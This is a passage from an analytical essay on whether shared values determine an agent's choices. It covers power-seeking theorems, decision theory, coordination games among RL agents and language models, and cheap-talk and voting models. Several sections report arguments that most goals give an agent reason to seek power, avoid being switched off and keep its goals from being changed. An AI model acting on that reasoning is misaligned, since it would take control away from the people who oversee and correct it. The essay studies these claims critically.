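Turner and colleagues' theorem holds even if the values aren't independent draws. Any four values, say 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the destinations in 24 ways. Whenever A has the highest value, swapping its value with B's puts the best destination beyond the hub. Different assignments stay different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour the hub road as favour A. Here the numbers are 18 and 6, because C and D can also be best. In general, if one set of long-run possibilities contains a copy of another, with different states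 in the corresponding places, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over some distribution of goals. If values are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, A is worth 1/2 on average and the best of B, C and D is worth 3/4, so the hub gives more power. They apply the theorem to Pac-Man: if going left means immediate death and going elsewhere keeps thousands of long-run possibilities open, most reward functions make it best not to go left, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score. By the same reasoning, most reward functions give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

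The theorem assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. If it cared only about its next step, and the hub and A were equally likely to be the better place to arrive, the other destinations would make no difference. The theorem also assumes that the agent chooses optimally among a finite number of states that it can observe. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, and finds that the tendency becomes more common as the power at stake increases.

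### When one position offers everything another does

Tarsney gives a more general account, which covers any finite tree of choices and chance events. Each position in the tree gives an agent access to a set of lotteries over final outcomes, one for each strategy it could follow from there. Tarsney makes very weak assumptions about the agent's random utility function: every outcome is treated alike, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent to everything.

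If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the agent can also improve on the smaller set's lotteries in every direction, it will almost certainly choose the larger set. This connects the earlier results. A household with the gauge can ignore the readings and do anything it could have done without them, and Tarsney points out that free information never takes a lottery away. Fisher's loan market similarly lets the owner of the later payment match any spending plan that the earlier payment allows. Survival fits less exactly, because we have to suppose that an agent that stays alive and does nothing can get whatever would have followed its death.

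An agent that goes to the hub can no longer reach A, so neither road offers everything the other does. We can say only that the hub offers a copy of what A offers, with B in A's place, plus two more destinations. Tarsney shows that such extra options don't always attract random agents. In one of his examples, an agent can accept a lottery with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes, or keep the choice between two other lotteries, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The third outcome has a 1/6 chance in every lottery, so agents who prefer the first outcome to the second accept the single lottery, and agents who prefer the second keep the choice. The two groups are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make a random agent more likely to keep the choice.

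There is also no complete ranking of positions by power that always predicts what random agents will prefer. Tarsney proves this with a choice, illustrated here with four outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, while an agent that is hard to please values one at 1 and three at 0.

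| Agent | Strikes out one outcome | Raises one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the other wants help reaching the one good outcome. Neither kind of control is more powerful for both of them. We can't predict the choice without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

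### Gallow's objection

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, even if we draw an agent's desires at random. He assumes that we expect every possible course of history to be equally desirable to the agent, that our uncertainty is symmetric around that expectation, and that learning how much the agent wants one history gives us no information about how much it wants the others. From these assumptions, he proves that for any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one.

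Gallow does find three biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If the desirability of each history follows the same normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected utility of an act has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i P_i^2}$$

where $P_i$ is the chance that the act leads to history $i$. This is $\sigma$ for an act with a certain result and $\sigma/2$ for one that makes four histories equally likely. Mixing good and bad histories brings the average towards the middle, so an act with an uncertain result is less likely to be the best of three or more (and less likely to be the worst). The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, three acts have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen. He adds that new technology and better thinking may have unpredictable results, in which case this bias works against them.

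He also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose that an agent could choose either of two prizes if it kept its present desires, but would certainly choose the first if it altered them. It compares the one history in which it alters its desires with the better of the two in which it keeps them. If we draw the values of the three histories independently from one distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal does not fail to pursue any goal it still has. That seems right about the agent after the change, but an expected-utility maximiser decides before the change, when it still has the old goal and can foresee how much the change will set that goal back.

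The last bias is towards acts that allow more choices later, and here Gallow's reasoning matches the hub example. If an agent can take a prize today or wait for another tomorrow, and faces the same choice each day for many days, most of its possible plans begin with waiting. But Gallow denies that this makes survival a common goal. Suppose the agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. Many plans begin with playing Russian roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so, other things equal, a random agent that commits itself to a plan will probably play.

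A commenter on Gallow's online draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that his result about pairs of acts compares the wrong things when there are several steps. In the hub example, a random agent is exactly as likely to prefer "go to A" to "go to the hub, then B" as the reverse, and the same holds for C and D. But three of the four plans begin with the hub, so the agent takes that road three times in four. The commenter then imagined an agent that makes a million small changes to the world and can use its first step to improve its technology, making every later change ten times as large. Most random goals would then seem to favour the improvement, even though any two complete plans would still be equally likely to win. Gallow replied that plans which begin by gaining power are more numerous but also leave more to chance, and he did not know which bias would be stronger. The commenter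 suggested removing both biases by making the world fully predictable and keeping the number of actions the same.

The commenter seems to be right about first moves, as the hub example shows. But the thesis still has two other problems.

### What the counting leaves out

One problem with this view is that agents may not pursue a means that would help them if it conflicts with other things they value. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him to pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says similarly that money from robbing a bank would help with many of his goals, but he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He therefore separates three claims: that power would help most agents, that most agents will pursue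 it, and that they will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. He thinks arguments for catastrophe need the third claim.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that instrumental convergence arguments tend to assume one overriding goal, while real goals require compromises. But an expected-utility maximiser can have many goals, since a single utility function can include fairness, friendship and money. The objection so depends on what the agent would have to give up. Tarsney considers agents that are averse to seeking power, and replies that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is just as likely to be attracted to seeking power. That reply preserves a bias towards power among agents we know nothing about, but it doesn't apply to someone we know dislikes robbing banks.

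A risk of crashing can also make most agents avoid the hub road. Suppose that half of those who take it crash, that every agent values a crash at 0, and that the value of each destination is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best of B, C and D is worth 3/4 on average, but the agent has only a 50% chance of reaching it, so the hub road is now best for only three agents in eight. If every destination is worth between 0.9 and 1, no agent takes the hub road, because a 50% chance of reaching the best destination is worth at most 0.5, while the other road guarantees at least 0.9.

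The other problem is that "most goals" depends on how we count goals. The figure of 3/4 comes from treating the destinations as unrelated. A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that agents should value similar worlds similarly. If B, C and D were nearly identical beaches and A was a mountain, an agent would mostly be choosing between beach and mountain, and the chance of it choosing the hub would fall to about 1/2. If we knew that every agent preferred the mountain, the chance would fall to zero. The commenter also argued that the only non-arbitrary way to count AI systems' goals is to count the goals that training actually produces. Turner and colleagues partly accept this, noting that their count gives every rearrangement equal weight, although designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

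Tarsney's conclusion lies between Gallow's and Bostrom's. He thinks the thesis has some truth but may predict little in a world where nobody can hope for anything like complete control, and where seeking power is risky and closes off other good options, such as a quiet private life. It would predict more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, which is the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. An agent with that ability could get roughly everything that any other position offers, so most agents would want it unless they already expected to do very well or would have to give up a lot to get it.

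### When everyone wants the same means

When agents affect one another, they can be worse off with information that each would have wanted if choosing alone, as Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971. Suppose two farmers know that a river will flood one of their fields, each equally likely, and that the dry field will earn 100 and the flooded one nothing. Each farmer's utility is the square root of income. If they agree in advance to share the income, each receives 50 for certain, with a utility of about 7.07. But if a public forecast reveals which field will flood before they can sign, the farmer with the dry field will refuse to share. If they know the forecast is coming, then before hearing it each farmer expects an even chance of 100 or nothing, with an expected utility of 5.

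Both farmers would therefore pay to keep the forecast from being published. This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, which assumes that the agent's options stay the same when its information improves. Here the forecast also informs the other farmer, which removes the option of sharing. The forecast would have done no harm if the farmers had signed an agreement to share before it was published.

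Agreement on the means can also cause conflict. Turner warns that AI systems with the wrong objectives would compete with people for limited resources. In the hub example, suppose two random agents arrive at the fork together and each road has room for only one. The probability that both want the hub road is 9/16, but the probability that they want the same destination is only 1/4. If they could travel directly to their destinations, and each destination had room for one, they would clash less than half as often. They might bargain over who takes the hub road, but they would need to only because their different goals recommend the same road.

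Power is not always scarce in this way. Tarsney describes a group ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion. Each of them has complete power over the toppings, and nobody's power reduces anyone else's. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer, because one can then secure an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. He leaves open exactly when an agent benefits from disempowering others, and Turner and colleagues likewise say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

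## The view that one set of values can leave several answers

An optimising agent's values may leave it with several best choices, or with none, rather than the single best choice assumed so far. Two agents could then share every final value and still act differently.

### When there is exactly one best choice

Suppose a household can build its flood wall to any height from 0 to 4 metres, and a wall of $h$ metres has an expected utility of

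$$U(h) = 60 + 20h - 5h^2$$

The best height is 2 metres, which is worth 80, and no other height is worth as much.

There is a best height because utility has no sudden jumps and the range of heights is limited and includes both its ends. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick state Karl Weierstrass's general theorem that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set always reaches a maximum. If the council allowed only walls lower than 2 metres, there would be no best height, because 1.9 metres is worse than 1.99, which is worse than 1.999, and so on. There can also be no best choice when the range is unlimited. *Convexity and uniqueness of solutions*, a page of course notes, gives the example of minimising $e^x$, which has no solution because $e^x$ gets ever closer to 0 as $x$ falls but never reaches it.

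There is only one best height for two further reasons. The set of available heights is convex, meaning that it includes every height between any two of its members. Utility is strictly concave, so the height midway between two others always has more utility than the average of their utilities. If two heights tied for best, the height midway between them would be available and better still, which is a contradiction. Lecture notes from Aalto University give this result, and notes from Charles University show that a weaker condition is enough. For a single quantity such as height, utility need only rise to a peak and then fall, with no flat stretches.

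Now suppose the builder sells only 1-metre and 3-metre walls. The highest achievable utility is 75, and both heights achieve it, so the household has two best choices. Tossing a coin to choose between them, even a biased one, also gives an expected utility of 75, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, not strictly concave.

The same thing happens when an agent makes a series of choices. Suppose there are finitely many situations and actions, and that the agent multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. The best value it can achieve from situation $s$ satisfies

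$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \right]$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that it leads to situation $s'$. Only one set of values can satisfy this equation. If two did, and the largest gap between them were $d$, then the right-hand sides could differ by at most $\gamma d$. So $d$ would be at most $\gamma d$, which is possible only if $d$ is zero.

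There may still be more than one best policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. Suppose a walker wants to reach a café two blocks east and two blocks north, and arriving is worth 100, reduced by 10% for each block walked. The best achievable value is $100 \times 0.9^4 = 65.61$. Six routes achieve it, so the walker's values don't determine whether to set off north or east.

### Ties and options that values leave unranked

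Decision theory allows ties between options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Decision Theory*, it recommends an option whose utility "equals or exceeds" that of every other option, and more than one option can meet that standard.

An agent's values can also fail to rank two options, which breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that the agent can compare any two. Suppose an agent cares about a river's salmon and the old mill beside it, but has no exact rate for trading one against the other. One plan scores 70 for the salmon and 30 for the mill, and another scores 30 and 70. If the agent's values are consistent with any weight $w$ on the salmon from 0.4 to 0.6, with $1 - w$ on the mill, the salmon plan is worth $30 + 40w$ and the mill plan $70 - 40w$. The mill plan is better by 54 to 46 when $w$ is 0.4, and the salmon plan is better by the same margin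 when $w$ is 0.6.

This is different from a tie, because any improvement to one of two tied plans would make it the better plan. But if we add 2 to both of the salmon plan's scores, it still loses by 54 to 48 when $w$ is 0.4 and wins by 56 to 46 when $w$ is 0.6.

An agent that chooses freely among unranked options can end up worse off, which cannot happen when the options are tied. The agent could swap the improved salmon plan for the mill plan, and then swap the mill plan for the original salmon plan. Each swap is consistent with its values, but it ends up 2 points worse off at every weight. It can avoid this by refusing any plan that is worse than one it has already given up, but then its choices depend on its history as well as its values.

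### Priors and unfinished searches

A utility function doesn't come with a prior, so the two coin-watchers in Aumann's example could have identical values, watch identical tosses and still bet differently. (It is also an idealisation to treat values as fixed, since the preferences that language models state can shift with context.)

Agents with the same values and prior may still reach different decisions if they start searching from different plans. Suppose walls come in whole metres, and heights from 0 to 4 metres are worth 70, 75, 72, 85 and 80. A household that starts with no wall and moves to a neighbouring height only if it is better will stop at 1 metre, because 2 metres is worse. A household that follows the same rule but starts with a plan for 4 metres will stop at 3. The first household has found a local optimum, which is better than its neighbours but, by the household's own standard,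 worth 10 points less than the best height. This can't happen with a concave utility function on a convex set, because every local maximum is also a global one. An ideal optimiser would compare all five heights, but no real agent can compare every possible plan.

### Newcomb's problem

Two agents can also share values and probabilities but disagree about how to combine them into a decision. The standard example is a puzzle that William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, describes an alien called Omega who offers people two boxes. Box A visibly holds $1,000. Box B is closed and holds either a million dollars or nothing. A person may take both boxes or only box B. Omega has already predicted the choice and put the million in box B only if it predicted that the person would take box B alone.

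Suppose Omega is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and the agent's utility is simply the number of dollars it receives. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent chooses the act:

$$\text{one box: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{two boxes: } 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

The evidential agent therefore takes one box, and would do so if Omega were right anything more than 50.05% of the time.

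Causal decision theory counts only what the act can bring about, and the agent's choice can't change what is already in box B. If $q$ is the probability that box B holds the million, then taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000q$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever $q$ is, so the causal agent takes both and usually leaves with $1,000.

Each side thinks the other is mistaken. A Stanford dissertation, *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984), favours taking both boxes and treats the problem as a counterexample to Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory. Jeffrey counts an act as desirable to the extent that the agent would welcome the news that it was going to do it. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, points out that causal theorists must therefore accept that a rational agent sometimes chooses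 the less desirable act, in Jeffrey's sense. They can reply that good news about the box is not a benefit of the act. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute. In the flood-wall problem, for instance, both theories give the same scores.

Logical decision theory is a third family. As the Alignment Forum's entry on *Newcomb's Problem* explains, an agent using this theory decides as though it were choosing the output of its own decision algorithm. Omega's prediction also depends on that output, so the agent takes only one box.

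The choice of decision theory also affects how copies treat each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if neither does. If the players are alike, each one's choice is evidence about the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that conditional probabilities can then favour cooperating, while causal probabilities favour refusing. Two copies of a program, each wanting money for itself, might therefore cooperate or not depending on which kind of probability they are designed to use, and their utility functions don't specify that.

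### Levers and fireworks

Even if we fix the prior, the search method and the decision theory, ties between options remain. They are harmless to an agent acting alone, but they matter when it has to match another agent's choice.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they receive a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The strangers have no shared names for the levers, so if each picks one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine and their expected reward is about 0.11. They do better to pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one that both can single out. But agents that train by "self-play", practising with a partner that learns alongside them, settle on one of the nine instead, and two agents that trained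 separately usually settle on different ones.

Hu and colleagues found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players build sequences of coloured cards, but each player sees only the other players' hands and must rely on a limited number of hints. The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random starting point. They then paired each agent with its own training partner and with agents trained separately by the same method.

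| Training method | With own partner | With others |
|---|---|---|
| SAD, a leading self-play method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Every agent tried to maximise the same score, and those in the first row were nearly perfect with their own partners. They failed with other partners because they had invented private codes. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

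Other-play, the remedy that Hu and colleagues proposed, trains an agent to do well with a partner for whom everything interchangeable has been shuffled:

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, $J$ is their expected score and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, pulling any one of the nine levers now earns only 1/9 on average, so the agent learns to pull the tenth. In Hanabi, $\phi$ shuffles the colours, so a code in which blue has a special meaning stops working, although the partner can still learn from a blue hint which cards are blue. Some codes still work after the shuffling, such as one where a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card".

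The researchers also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The result is encouraging, but the test was small and none of the players were experts.

Other-play can itself leave ties. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) describe two players who choose between two levers twice, gaining 1 each time they match and losing 1 each time they don't. They have to pick at random in the first round. If they happen to match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Each plan is optimal under other-play, with an expected total of 0.5, but if one player repeats and the other switches, the expected total is −0.5.

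Treutlein and colleagues also observe that this problem does not arise in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, any optimal strategy for one player works equally well against any optimal strategy for the other. Opponents with exactly opposite values can therefore choose their optimal strategies independently, while partners with identical values may need to coordinate theirs.

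### Coordination with unfamiliar partners since 2020

Agents that avoided private codes used to score lower with their own partners. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that, in three-player Hanabi, agents trained with its basic method scored 20.52 with their own partners and 20.41 with others, while agents trained with other-play scored 23.98 and 17.36.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, largely removed this cost by rewarding agents for acting less predictably during training. In a game with a single round, the agents maximise

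$$J(\pi) + \alpha \cdot \text{entropy}(\pi)$$

where entropy measures how evenly the agents spread their probability over the available actions and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Entropy is strictly concave, so a large enough bonus restores the condition that guaranteed a single best height for the wall. In one example, two agents earn 2 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, lose 2 if one chooses each, and earn 1 if either chooses action 3. When $\alpha$ is 1.0 or less, different training runs settle on different actions, but at 1.2 they all favour action 3. After training, the agents drop the randomness and take only their most probable actions.

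The same change works in Hanabi:

| Players | Bonus | With own partners | With others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | High | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 4 | Low | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | High | 24.34 | 24.10 |

Forkel and colleagues prove that with a large enough bonus, an idealised form of training reaches the same policy from any starting point. (They have withdrawn a further claim about training in noisy steps, after finding a mistake in its proof.) That policy isn't always good. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the bonus needed for every run to reach the same policy is so large that the agents can no longer learn to play effectively.

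These tests pair agents that differ mainly in their random starting points, but real partners would probably differ more. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained other-play agents with 22 different implementations and compared the 11 whose agents played well enough with their own partners. In Yokai, agents from different implementations scored 4.85 together, and separately trained agents from the same implementation scored 4.89. The details of the code therefore made no measurable difference, though the test covered only one game and one method. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), most earlier methods did substantially worse when partners were trained by different methods than when both used the same one. These remedies therefore seem to require the designers to agree on a method.

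*OvercookedV2* (2025), a study of a game in which players cook together, attributes part of the drop in scores with new partners to the unfamiliar situations they create, rather than to private codes. Training from more varied starting positions greatly improved those scores. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) likewise reports that practising in many kitchens prepares an agent for new partners better than practising with many partners.

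It is less clear how well this carries over to people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, call playing Hanabi with humans an unsolved challenge and provide artificial partners trained on over 100,000 human games. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) says that researchers rarely check whether agents' scores with each other predict their scores with people, and describes a planned test with 100 participants.

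### Language models and the cat-or-dog game

Language models can use the meanings of words, an advantage the Hanabi agents lacked. As *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Thomas Schelling argued that people often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. Doing the same can help language models, but Hayler, Chirra and colleagues found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) that it often doesn't.

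In the simplest game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. They each gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal for free by switching a light on or off, or give up 5 to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal. If they had agreed what the light meant, they could gain 10 every time. They haven't, so Alice should remove the wall, which guarantees 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but still switched the light on for "cat". GPT-5.2 treated "dog" as the natural meaning.

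Newer models don't reliably do better. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 removes the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removes it far less often than GPT-5.2 did. But mixed teams aren't always worse than uniform ones. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that Hanabi teams combining a stronger and a weaker language model score between the two models' own results.

A feature that stands out can also lead a model to choose an option with a lower payoff. Hayler and colleagues offered models a choice between a lever that paid slightly more and one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the better-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

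### How much a tie-breaking rule can fix

Someone who thinks that fixed values settle a decision can accept most of these results and deny that they matter. Tied options are equally good by the system's values, so it loses nothing by picking any of them. If copies of the system have to choose the same option, their designer can give them all the same rule, such as "pull the lowest-numbered of the best levers".

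This seems right for ties. Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play combined with a shared tie-breaking rule is optimal for players who share a training method but not labels. In their experiments, each player trains up to 32 policies, scores them with an arbitrary function that all the players share, and keeps the highest-scoring one.

A rule can also make copies agree where their options are not tied, but it doesn't make their choice good. Copies that all start their search with no wall will all build 1 metre and lose 10 points. If a rule fixed the weight on salmon at 0.5, the two plans would rank equally and any improvement to one would make it the better plan, but the rule would add something to the agent's values. Newcomb's problem is not a tie under either theory, because the evidential agent thinks that taking both boxes costs $979,000 and the causal agent thinks that taking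 one costs $1,000. A designer can install one of the theories, but the utility function doesn't determine which.

Being identical is also not enough for agents to share a rule. When Hayler and colleagues told models that their partner was an identical copy, the models did worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise switched the light on whichever animal it saw. Many models also tried to use alphabetical order as a rule, but that order depends on the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

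Independent designers may have no authority to choose a rule for them, but Treutlein and colleagues think the designers could still agree on general principles. Hayler and colleagues tried this by giving models written instructions to avoid arbitrary conventions, and the models then consistently removed the wall. The instructions reduced GPT-5.2's failures in five of nine games. But they also led models to take the safe option in games where the models could have developed a convention as they played.

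A shared rule can be harmful when copies need to do different things. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to name, for example, a city or a letter of the alphabet. When the reward was for matching, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When the reward was for differing, copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Two players who picked letters at random would match 4% of the time, and the models improved when told to list many answers and choose one at random. If two copies meet at a one-lane bridge, a rule that tells them both to go first will make them collide. They could let the one with the lower serial number go first, but only if each knows both numbers.

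## The view that shared values make coordination cheaper

Two copies of a program that meet at a one-lane bridge need a rule about which goes first, but once they have one, neither gains by breaking it. Agents with different values often do gain by breaking a rule, misleading others or holding out for their own favourite option, so groups spend time and money on contracts, inspections and haggling. The argument for uniform values is that they remove most of the need for this. Agents with one goal can still miscoordinate, as the Hanabi players did, so the claim is only that shared values reduce the time and money that coordination takes.

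### Two wardens and a telephone

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied the extreme case of shared values in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They define a team as a group whose members share one utility function but see different things and control different actions. The problem is to give each member a rule for acting on what they see, so that the rules together maximise the team's expected utility.

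Suppose two wardens each watch one of the two streams that feed a river. Each stream is high half the time, independently of the other. If both are high, the river floods a village unless at least one warden diverts a stream onto a hay meadow. The flood causes a loss of 100, and diverting a stream causes a loss of 20. Both wardens want to minimise the expected total loss.

If neither warden diverts, the expected cost is 25. If each diverts whenever her own stream is high, it is 20. They do best if one diverts whenever her stream is high and the other never does, which has an expected cost of 10. With a telephone, the second warden can report on her stream, so the first needs to divert only when both are high. The expected cost then falls from 10 to 5, so the telephone is worth 5 to the team.

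The wardens follow different rules despite sharing the same values, and someone has to decide which of them does the diverting. But the team only has to spend effort on passing information along. Nobody has to check the second warden's reports, because a false one would set back her goals exactly as much as the first warden's.

### The biased engineer

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an adviser can convey when he can say anything without penalty, nobody can check it, and he wants something slightly different from the person he advises. Suppose an engineer knows the best height $x$ for a household's flood wall, on a scale from 0 to 1. The household knows only that every height is equally likely to be the best. Its loss is the squared distance between the height it builds and $x$. The engineer wants the wall to be higher by $b$, so his loss is the squared distance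 between the height built and $x + b$. Both of them know $b$.

If $b$ is 0, the engineer can report $x$. If $b$ is 0.1 and the household believes whatever he says, he will report $x + 0.1$. The household will expect this and subtract 0.1, so he will add more, and no exact report is credible.

A vague report can still be credible. Suppose the engineer says only "low" or "high", and the dividing line is at $c$. The household then builds to the middle of whichever range he names, which is $c/2$ or $(1+c)/2$. If the best height is exactly $c$, he must be indifferent between the two messages, so the wall he wants must be halfway between those two heights:

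$$c + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{2} + \frac{1+c}{2}\right)$$

This gives $c = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2b$, which is 0.3 when $b$ is 0.1. The household builds to 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If the engineer sees that the best height is 0.29, he wants a wall of 0.39. That is slightly closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully says "low".

With more messages, the same condition makes each range longer than the one below it by $4b$. Over $N$ messages these additions come to $2N(N-1)b$, and they have to leave some room for the lowest range. The largest possible number of messages is therefore the largest whole number $N$ for which

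$$2N(N-1)b < 1$$

At $b = 0.1$, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the engineer can use at most two messages. When $b$ is 0.25 or more, the engineer can't use even two, and so conveys no information.

| Bias $b$ | Most messages | Household's average loss with advice | Household's loss if the engineer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
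| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |

The last column is $b^2$, because an engineer who could decide for himself would build exactly $b$ too high. At every positive bias in the table, the household would do better to let him decide than to ask for his advice. At small biases, then, most of the household's loss comes from the difficulty of getting an honest answer, and much less comes from the difference in values itself. The engineer also loses from this difficulty. At $b = 0.1$, his average loss is about 0.041 when he can send only two messages, but it would be 0.01 if the household knew $x$.

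When the bias is small, the household loses roughly $b/3$ from poor advice. If the engineer's values become ten times closer to the household's, this loss falls only about tenfold, while the loss from letting him decide falls a hundredfold.

Shared values make honest advice possible but don't guarantee it. Even at $b = 0$, if the household ignores everything the engineer says, he has no reason to say anything informative. The limits in the table apply only to a single adviser. A household that consults several advisers with opposed interests may learn more.

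### Three households and a vote

Groups can also have trouble when everyone is honest and knows all the facts. Suppose three households have to choose by majority vote whether to build a wall, dredge the river or move to higher ground.

| Household | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wall | dredge | move |
| B | dredge | move | wall |
| C | move | wall | dredge |

A and C prefer the wall to dredging, A and B prefer dredging to moving, and B and C prefer moving to the wall. Each household has a clear ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. If the households vote on the wall and dredging first, the wall wins and then loses to moving. Starting with dredging and moving leads to the wall, and starting with the wall and moving leads to dredging. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result, so the households have a reason to fight over the order. If they reopened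 the question whenever a majority wanted a change, they could keep paying for new plans forever.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule does not solve the general problem. Suppose voters rank three or more options, and the rule follows any unanimous preference and compares two options only by how the voters rank those two. Then either one voter always gets their way or the rule sometimes fails to give a consistent ranking.

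Three households with identical rankings would never produce a voting cycle, but households with different rankings usually avoid one too. If every ranking of the three plans is equally likely for each household, only 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or about 6%. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that some kinds of disagreement never produce one. If the households differ only over the height of a wall, and each likes a height less the further it is from its favourite, the middle household's favourite beats every other height in a majority vote. We can therefore predict a group's voting better from how its members' values differ than from how many values they hold.

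### The Sears Tower and the extra dollars

The dinner companions who preferred different restaurants still wanted above all to meet. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tests whether a landmark or a convention settles the choice in cases like this, as we might expect.

In one experiment, 60 people imagined playing a game with a randomly chosen University of Chicago student. Each player goes either to the Sears Tower, then the city's most famous building, or to the AT&T Building across the street. Each receives $100 if they go to the same building, and nothing otherwise. The Sears Tower was chosen by 90% of people. Two people drawn at random from such a population would match about 82% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed coins.

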